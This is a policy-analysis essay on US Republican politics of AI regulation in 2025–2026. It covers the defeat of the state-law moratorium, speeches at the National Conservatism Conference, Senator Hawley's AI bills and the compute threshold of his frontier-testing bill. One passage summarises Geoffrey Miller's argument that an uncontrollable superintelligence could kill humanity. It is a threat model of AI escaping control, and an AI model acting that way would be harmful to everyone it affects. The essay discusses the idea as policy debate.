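Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision* that a "hodgepodge" of state laws would "give our adversaries a leg up". Cruz's committee titled its fact sheet "Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race". Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the ban would stop Democratic states from "handing our future to Communist China", according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

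The argument holds only if state laws seriously slow AI development, and the evidence for that was thin. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states that year, but most bills never become law. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the ban to name contradictory state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a contradiction. Differing definitions do cost companies money, and would burden small companies most. Still, many of the laws at risk dealt with deepfakes, rent-setting software and automated phone calls, which have little to do with who builds the most capable models. Chinese companies had also narrowed the gap with American ones even though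 China regulated AI more strictly than the United States did.

Supporters justified the ban as a way to beat China in the AI race, but Hawley, who wrote the decoupling bill, opposed it. So did the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind Project 2025. Its analyst Daniel Cochrane told the Associated Press that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

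### Hawley, Greene and the governors

Hawley promised to try to kill the provision soon after the House passed it. He told NOTUS that he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights", citing people's right to protect their personal data and artists' right to protect their work. In early June he was working with Democrats on an amendment to force a vote, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). His opposition was unusual at that stage, since NOTUS found most Republican senators receptive to the provision's aim, even if they had not read it.

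Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill in May, but on 3 June she admitted that she had not known it contained the ban. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no. The bill would have failed by one vote if she had. She threatened to oppose it if it returned from the Senate with the ban intact, which gave Republican leaders a practical reason to take her objection seriously.

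Opponents in the Senate needed four Republican votes to remove the ban, if all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn reportedly sent the majority leader, John Thune, a letter opposing the ban that Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had also signed.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors (2025) to congressional leaders on 27 June. Montana's governor signed despite the broadband money. The governors praised the rest of the bill and asked Congress to remove this one part. As examples of state laws, they cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI. In response to the China argument, they wrote that the states had already restricted land purchases by Chinese companies, but that the country "should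 not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win an industrial contest.

### The five-year compromise

Blackburn had been the ban's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, so Cruz tried to win her over. On Sunday 29 June they agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn wanted to save the ELVIS Act, a state law against AI copies of an artist's voice that Tennessee's country music industry had championed. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. The R Street Institute welcomed the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

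The exemptions were weaker than they looked. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) protects "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child online safety, but only where they address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". If a state banned chatbots from holding sexual conversations with children, a company could argue that a law about chatbots is not generally applicable or, failing that, that it burdened AI too heavily. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that even the ELVIS Act might not survive.

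### The night of 30 June

Tina Nguyen reconstructed the next 24 hours in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, for The Verge. On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room* to attack the deal. Davis called the provision "AI amnesty" and told viewers to contact their senators. He later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone and promised that his audience would support her if she withdrew. Meanwhile, advocacy groups sent Senate leaders an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI showing that the exemptions might not work.

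Blackburn announced at about eight that evening that she was leaving the deal. She said that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). An hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the provision. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the likely vote to 50–50, and a tie would have kept the ban. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then joined them.

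Cruz's last hope was a public endorsement from Trump, which never came. By Davis's account, he had been asking the president and his aides to stay out of it, while Cruz, Sacks and Lutnick pressed for an endorsement. After four in the morning Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he blamed its collapse on "outside interests". The opponents he listed included China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but not the Republican governors. He then withdrew the five-year version, which left the ten-year text in the bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove that text, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the ban.

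Nguyen gave Bannon and Davis most of the credit. They were also her main sources for that claim, although Republican staff and lobbyists agreed, as did a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gave more credit to the groups that spread the legal analysis. Both efforts probably mattered, because the analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal and the callers made it harder for her to stay.

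### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Only about four of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the ban were needed to defeat it. Once Collins had joined and Trump had stayed silent, the rest had no reason to defend it, since they would have gone on record for an unpopular measure and lost anyway. Cruz said as much when he suggested a voice vote, in which individual votes aren't recorded, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". The 99–1 count exists only because Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote.

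Some senators may also have wanted to protect the rest of the bill, which faced another close vote in the House and a Fourth of July deadline. The Senate passed the bill later that day on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported.

Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins opposed the ban while the outcome was still open. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska later cosponsored the amendment, and Woolf counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had voiced concerns. Between four and eight Republicans therefore arguably took a position of their own. Even Blackburn had been ready to accept a five-year ban as late as the morning of the last day.

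The final count shows that almost no senator wanted to defend the measure in public. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, reported by PYMNTS, found that Americans opposed the ban by three to one and Trump voters by two to one. The institute is a pro-family group, and a neutral pollster might have found a smaller gap, but senators apparently judged public opinion similarly.

### Which objections carried weight

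The evidence is strongest for children and creative artists, because Blackburn changed her position twice over their protection. She joined Cruz when she believed that the deal protected them and left when she no longer believed it. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, was among the bereaved parents who wrote to Congress, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a child protection law that her legislature had just passed.

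Thierer, whose proposal had just lost, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was the "differentiating factor". His account is more credible because he had every reason to prefer another explanation, such as a badly drafted deal. Distrust of Big Tech also explains why an attack on "amnesty" worked so well, since many conservatives were still angry about how social media companies had moderated posts during the pandemic and elections.

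The states' rights argument drew the most opponents to the ban. Besides the governors, 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. But several leading opponents supported states' rights only conditionally. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws "until" it had passed federal protections that would override them, and she later sponsored a single federal rulebook. Governors have an interest in their own powers whatever the subject, so their letter is weak evidence of how they would view a federal testing law.

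Jobs came up often but had little visible effect on the outcome. The legislators' letter mentioned job displacement, according to StateScoop, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said the ban would leave workers unprotected. But the Cruz–Blackburn deal contained no exemption for laws about work, and Blackburn accepted it anyway.

Campaigners were mostly the ones who feared catastrophe. Groups that worry about extreme risks lobbied hard against the ban, and Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. But the compromise did not exempt state laws on frontier AI. New York's legislature had just passed such a law, the RAISE Act, which would require safety testing of powerful models, and no Republican senator made saving it a condition of support. Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups"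 more than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. Nobody can check that, but the terms of the compromise support it.

### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill. Trump now supported it openly and threatened to sue states that regulated AI and cut their federal funding, according to UnHerd (2025). Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Sanders and the Democratic governor of California, Gavin Newsom, all opposed it. In a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025), House members called July's 99–1 vote "a clear, bipartisan message", which overstates what the vote showed. The November attempt failed. The populists were defying the president this time, unlike in July, but the outcome doesn't show that their opposition was decisive, because a defence bill normally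 needs 60 votes in the Senate and the Democrats could have blocked it without any Republican votes.

Trump then signed an executive order in December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome.

In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, put forward a discussion draft that did offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. For three years states could not regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable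 risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft would leave most state laws on chatbots and children in place but take away much of the states' power over the most dangerous models. The 2025 ban had threatened both kinds of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but still opposed the preemption. State politicians also objected. State Senator Michael Moore's office reported in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) that the signatories of a letter against it came from 42 states. Senators addressed the question in their own draft that September.

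### A coalition that could block

The moratorium's opponents were united only in wanting to stop it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described the difficulty in *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Removing the ban let Tennessee keep its law on voices, Texas keep its law on children, and California remain free to regulate frontier models, without any of them having to approve of the others' laws.

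To pass a federal testing law, Hawley would have to persuade governors who had just defended state powers to accept a federal regulator, and they would first ask whether the law replaced their own. He would also need 13 Republican votes, far more than the four that were enough to defeat the moratorium. The July vote shows at most eight Republicans with doubts about the moratorium, mostly for reasons unrelated to testing.

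The vote also did not show that these Republicans would defy Trump. Davis worked to keep the president quiet because he expected a public endorsement of the ban to turn votes against his side, and the technology lobbyists wanted an endorsement because they expected the same effect.

The ban's supporters relied on hostility to China. It played no part in uniting the opponents, and the populists won by persuading other Republicans that children and state laws mattered more. A China hawk who voted with Hawley that night had accepted that the United States could have some AI rules and still compete with China, but had not endorsed cutting ties with it.

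## Speeches at the National Conservatism Conference and Hawley's bills on data, jobs and children

Two months after the Senate removed the moratorium, several of its leading opponents spoke at the fifth National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, in Washington. NatCon is an annual meeting of the nationalist right, and many of the speakers and guests in 2025 worked for the Trump administration. Nearly half of the panels dealt with technology, according to Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*. Earlier conferences had mostly discussed technology in relation to censorship and economic power, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). This time Hawley attacked the technology companies, Steve Bannon demanded a break with China, and a psychology professor warned that AI could exterminate humanity.

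### Hawley on transhumanism and power

Hawley spoke on 4 September. He began with Gilgamesh, the legendary king who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent, and he compared the "tech barons" of Silicon Valley to him. His target was transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. His argument has four steps:

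1. The American republic depends on the worth and the liberty of the common man.
2. Transhumanism denies the common man's worth.
3. AI, as companies now build it, threatens the common man's liberty by giving more power to people who already have the most.
4. AI could develop differently, but only if government directs it.

Hawley quoted the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley as evidence that transhumanists despise ordinary people. Huxley wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite. He added that anyone who wants to overcome common limits wants to replace common people, starting with farmers and builders, who live by bodily labour. This is the weakest part of the speech, because vaccines and spectacles also overcome common limits, and wanting them doesn't imply contempt for anyone. Hawley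 also named no living technologist who shares Huxley's views, though he insisted that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

The argument about power is better because it doesn't depend on what anyone in Silicon Valley believes. Hawley said that smartphones, social media and the trade in personal data had each moved power from users to companies, and that AI would go further by taking away people's work. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly". That is surely too fast, but a slower change would still leave many workers without an income while the owners of the machines grew richer. Hawley left out that cheap AI might also give ordinary people more power, for instance by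 letting them run a small business without hiring a lawyer.

Hawley then proposed that the government reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, making contracts and advising on critical medical treatment. He would also give people property rights in their data, repeal Section 230, and make companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Congress would set strict standards for chatbots that children use and leave the states free to regulate.

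Hawley devoted only one sentence of these proposals to frontier AI, saying that the government should inspect "all of these frontier AI systems" so that the public could better understand what the companies planned to build. He introduced the testing bill 25 days later, but in this speech he justified inspections as a response to corporate secrecy. He did not mention loss of control or mass death, and the worst future he described was a caste system in which genetically modified people ruled over everyone else. A listener persuaded by this speech might be content with a law that made companies disclose their plans, even if nobody could stop a dangerous model. His office's summary, *ICYMI* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), concentrated on workers and children and left out the inspections.

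Hawley mentioned China once, when he said that AI's promoters "insist it will defeat China". He listed this among their grand promises, alongside the claim that AI will save the world. His audience would have cheered an attack on Beijing, but he treated competition with China as something the industry uses to sell AI. He did not argue for decoupling, although his own bill on it had been in committee for seven months.

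### Bannon's call to "hard decouple"

"We must decouple and hard decouple starting tomorrow morning," Bannon said of China in his closing remarks the same day, according to Stepman (2025), in *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It 'Existential' Threat*. He meant the whole relationship, while Hawley's bill covers only AI. Bannon considered Beijing the greatest external threat to the United States and saw the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as sideshows. He said the American ruling class had made a "Faustian pact" with China that enriched both the Communist Party and the technology oligarchs.

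Bannon also wanted to send hundreds of thousands of Chinese students home, because the Communist Party needs technical expertise. This demand went further than the decoupling bill. The Washington Examiner pointed out in *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference* that it also contradicted the president, who had announced a month earlier that the country would accept 600,000 Chinese students as part of a trade deal. It isn't clear that expelling the students would weaken China. Those already trained in American laboratories would take their knowledge home, although later students could not acquire it.

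Bannon granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but compared it to a bottomless pit, with a downside "that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He didn't try to describe that downside, and instead said that he didn't want Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, to make decisions for the American people. He also told Trump to refuse the companies an "AI amnesty", the phrase Mike Davis had used against the moratorium in June. Bannon came closer than Hawley to voicing all three motives in one speech, but he used the unknown danger of AI mainly as another reason to distrust the companies.

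Neither man accepted that the United States must let its companies build AI as fast as possible to beat China. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies rejected that argument outright, telling the conference that the call to beat China offered Americans "a barren life" in which they would have to give up even a happier future for their children. He suggested that conservatives work with labour unions, which have long experience of technological change.

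### Miller's case against superintelligence

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued for stopping the most advanced AI altogether. He spoke on the first day, in a session on "AI and the American Soul", and later posted his text online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He focused on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all the humans who have ever lived. Leading companies say they want to build it, and Miller expected it to arrive soon enough to endanger his two toddlers before they finish high school.

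His argument about extinction begins with how companies make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software and can inspect it for faults, but a large language model gets its abilities from training on trillions of fragments of text, which leaves it with over a trillion numerical connections. A person would need about 130,000 years to read them aloud and would still not know how the system works. Developers therefore cannot ensure that it will act in human interests, he argues, and if they build something far more capable than people in the same way, it could kill everyone and nobody could stop it.

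Miller added that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all warned of extinction. He put the chance of doom at well over 50%, and said most AI safety experts put it at 20% or more. His explanation of how training works supports the claim that developers can't rule out a disaster, but it doesn't show that a disaster is more likely than not. For the probability, he relied on other people's estimates and his own judgement.

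Because he had found that many people think extinction too speculative or too distant, he spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. His most careful argument was about work. He said a machine that can learn any job faster than a person would also take the new jobs that economists often say technology creates. Families would then depend on government welfare, and the government on taxes from a few AI companies, at a cost he put at $20 trillion a year. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and complained that the administration guarded the country's physical borders while ignoring its "digital borders".

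Miller responded to the fear that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by building a weapon while the other holds back, so neither trusts a promise to stop. Miller thought superintelligence was different because its builders would lose control of it, and he described the two countries as racing off a cliff. He argued that once both governments understood this, neither would want to cheat on a global ban. He thought Xi Jinping might agree to one because the Communist Party would also lose power to superintelligence.

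This works if both governments are almost certain of disaster, but less well if they put the risk at 20%. A ruthless government might accept that risk if it believed it had a four in five chance of controlling the system and dominating its rivals. Miller himself called for treaties with aggressive enforcement, which would hardly be necessary if nobody was tempted to cheat.

A ban of this kind also requires an agreement with China's government, which Bannon wanted to isolate. Isolation and agreement aren't strictly incompatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. But Bannon's supporters would have to accept a treaty with a party they consider an existential threat, and Miller's supporters would have to trust that China would still cooperate after being cut off from American trade and universities.

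Miller wanted conservatives to ally with people who work on AI risk, but one of those people objected online that he had demonized much of their community.

### Sankar's reply

Hours after his talk, Miller used a question period to challenge Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to the US government. Sankar had just told a panel on heroism that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller replied that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism. He called its members secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment and saw humanity as merely a starting stage for superintelligence.

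Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future. He said that the "genie is out of the bottle" and that enterprising Americans could use AI as a tool to spread their country's values.

Sankar's distinction between the technology and its makers' ideology is a fair answer to much of what Miller said that afternoon and to Hawley's use of Huxley. An engineer with strange religious ideas can still make a useful tool, and Hawley accepted that AI could make workers more productive. But Sankar's answer does not address extinction, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference whether its builders are patriots. He also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, since his company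 sells AI.

Few people at the conference seemed to agree with him, Nguyen reported. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, did share some of his optimism. Ball told her that he could have a reasonable discussion with conservatives about making chatbots safer for children, but not with people who wanted "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

### Lawsuits over data and defective products

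Hawley's bills are more conventional than his speech. He and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act on 21 July 2025, six weeks before the conference. The text in AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025) would require companies to get a person's clear consent before using their personal data or copyrighted work, including to train AI. People could sue a company that didn't for their losses, three times its profit from the data or $1,000, whichever was largest, and possibly for punitive damages.

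Under the bill, a company could not rely on consent written into its terms of service or force users into private arbitration. If it trained a model on blog posts by ten million people without asking them, the minimum damages alone could reach $10 billion. Consent is the only defence in the bill, so companies might be unable to rely on fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying without permission.

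Blumenthal argued that consumers should not have to depend on government enforcement, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. But the bill is worded as loosely as the decoupling bill. It applies to almost any commercial use of information about a person and makes no exception for journalism. Read literally, it would let a politician sue a newspaper for an unflattering profile, though a court would almost certainly reject the suit on free speech grounds.

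PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats. The Judiciary Committee received the bill on the day the senators introduced it and has taken no action since, according to Congress Docket's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*.

The AI LEAD Act also relies on lawsuits. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced it with Hawley on 29 September 2025, the same day as the testing bill. The act would treat AI systems as products, making developers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn users of dangers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

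Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue under the AI LEAD Act, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A business that uses an AI system would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. It could also have to pay if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and would then have to try to recover the money. The act would apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

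The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who could receive legal papers before it could offer its systems there. DeepSeek could therefore stay in the American market by appointing an agent and accepting the same liability as OpenAI, whereas the decoupling bill would ban its models. Hawley supports both bills, but if both became law, the agent requirement would matter little for Chinese companies.

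AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists two Republicans, one Democrat and one independent as cosponsors, and no action after the bill's introduction. PolicyRisk names them as Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Welch and Angus King of Maine. All but Hawley joined in March 2026.

### Counting lost jobs

At NatCon, Hawley had called for reserving most jobs for humans. The bill he introduced with Mark Warner on 5 November, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would only require reporting on how AI affects jobs. Public companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results and decide which large private companies must report too.

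Companies would have to judge for themselves whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI, and the bill sets no penalty for answering falsely or not answering. A company might blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, because investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient. Another might hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. Warner argued for the bill by saying that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Published figures would still be better than executives' predictions, which Hawley had to use in his speech.

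AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* listed two Democratic cosponsors for this modest bill and no Republicans besides Hawley. The bill remained in the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*.

### Chatbots and children

Hawley's GUARD Act, introduced with Blumenthal on 28 October 2025, has gone further than any of these. It would ban companies from offering minors "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a lasting personal relationship. The U.S. Senate's revised *GUARD Act* (2026) would require companies to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Every chatbot, including those for adults, would have to state at the start of each conversation that it was not human.

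The act would also create two crimes. A company could face a fine of up to $250,000 per offence if it knowingly or recklessly released a chatbot that engaged minors in sexual conversation, or one that encouraged them to harm themselves or others. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well as the act does.

Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the wording was too broad, as The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. For example, the definition of a companion can include a chatbot that simulates a relationship and responds to a user's "emotional disclosures", which might describe a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations. A cautious company might check everyone's age, so adults would have to provide identification even to talk about a bad day at work.

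According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots. The latest step listed in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* came on 11 May, when the bill was placed on the Senate's calendar. This allows a floor vote but doesn't guarantee one.

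### Which bills Republicans joined

The U.S. Senate's official record of the *GUARD Act* (2026) lists 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans. None of Hawley's other AI bills in the table has more than one Republican supporter besides Hawley. For the testing bill, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one cosponsor from each party. The figures exclude Hawley but include Durbin, the main sponsor of the AI LEAD Act.

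| Bill | Purpose | Other Republicans | Democrats and independents | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling bill | End AI ties with China | 0 | 0 | Sent to committee, January 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Require consent for use of data and creative work | 0 | 2 | Sent to committee, July 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Make developers liable for defective AI | 1 | 3 | Introduced, September 2025 |
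| Testing bill | Require federal testing of frontier AI | 1 | 1 | Sent to committee, September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Keep companion chatbots from minors | 6 | 13 | Placed on Senate calendar, May 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Report layoffs due to AI | 0 | 2 | Sent to committee, November 2025 |

Hawley worked to recruit cosponsors for the GUARD Act, which may explain part of the gap. Katie Britt was the only other Republican on the bill at first. Tom Cotton, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah had joined by December, when Hawley's office announced their support, and Blackburn and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska joined later.

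But Republican interest in regulating children's use of chatbots doesn't depend on Hawley, since Republicans who had not joined his bill also wrote their own. John Curtis of Utah introduced one with the California Democrat Adam Schiff in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Jon Husted of Ohio introduced another a month later with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

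Concern for children is not enough to win a bill wide support. Durbin and Hawley also presented the AI LEAD Act as a way to help injured children, but only Blackburn joined them. The most likely reason is that the act would let anyone who suffers harm sue an AI developer. The main association of trial lawyers endorsed it, which is likely to put off Republicans who have spent decades trying to limit lawsuits against business. The GUARD Act, by contrast, leaves enforcement to attorneys general and covers a narrow set of products.

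The attorney general also could not use the act to write rules on the development or general operation of AI beyond what it expressly covers. This limit matters for testing because a senator could vote for the act and still oppose federal control of frontier models without contradiction.

The unanimous committee vote should be read as cautiously as the 99–1 vote on the moratorium. Few senators would want to vote against a child safety bill in front of bereaved parents. Cotton's record is better evidence of what the six Republicans wanted. He had backed Hawley against China in 2019, but of the 2025 bills, he signed on to the children's bill and not the decoupling bill.

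### Hawley's strategy in 2026

In a January 2026 interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, Hawley urged Republicans to rally around protecting children from chatbots and keeping electricity bills down while companies build data centres. He said that meeting parents whose children had been harmed had convinced him "to my core" that Congress must act. Higher electricity prices were "not speculative", he said, because voters already felt that their bills were too high. He had discussed both issues with Trump, and they suit a Republican who wants to restrain AI companies without openly breaking with the president.

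In June, Hawley added jobs to his concerns about AI. Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, written for The Free Press, described how the council of Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000 people, approved a $6 billion data centre despite hours of objections from residents. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for reelection. Hawley wanted laws requiring data centre companies to supply their own power and to protect residential electricity rates and local water.

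Hawley's tone was milder than at NatCon. He now called AI a tool that could do good or harm, and admitted that automation might create new kinds of work. But he repeated his argument about power, warning that Big Tech wanted a "technocratic oligarchy" and that some men would use the technology to conquer others. He also complained of pressure to prevent a floor vote on the GUARD Act.

Hawley devoted the article's part on safety entirely to children. He wrote that the "most dangerous frontier" of AI was "your child's bedroom", rather than the boardroom or the battlefield. Someone worried about loss of control would have chosen differently. He did not discuss testing frontier models or mention China in the article. His office introduced it with a list of six of his AI bills, which included the testing bill but not the decoupling bill.

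## The September 2025 bill to require federal testing of frontier AI

The testing bill is the only one of Hawley's AI bills that deals directly with loss of control. Blumenthal was its only original cosponsor. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had championed the moratorium, while the decoupling bill was before the Judiciary Committee.

The senators presented the bill mainly as a check on companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025), Hawley complained that the risks of Big Tech's products were growing "unchecked and underreported" and wanted Congress to defend national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Neither man mentioned China or loss of control in these statements, but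 a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* referred to loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries". The bill covers catastrophic risk in much more depth than the senators' statements.

### Which models the bill covers

Under the bill's text, an "advanced" AI system is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers rarely publish the total, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

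training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from the same text takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the bill applies. Its developer could still avoid the bill by ending training about a sixth early.

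Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest new model had 1.6 trillion parameters, used 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly suggest that the bill covers the model.

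The research group Epoch AI tracks the computing power behind AI models. The first it found above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The table combines Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates with the calculation for DeepSeek.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Far below |
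| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Probably above |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Above |

Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be above the threshold. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

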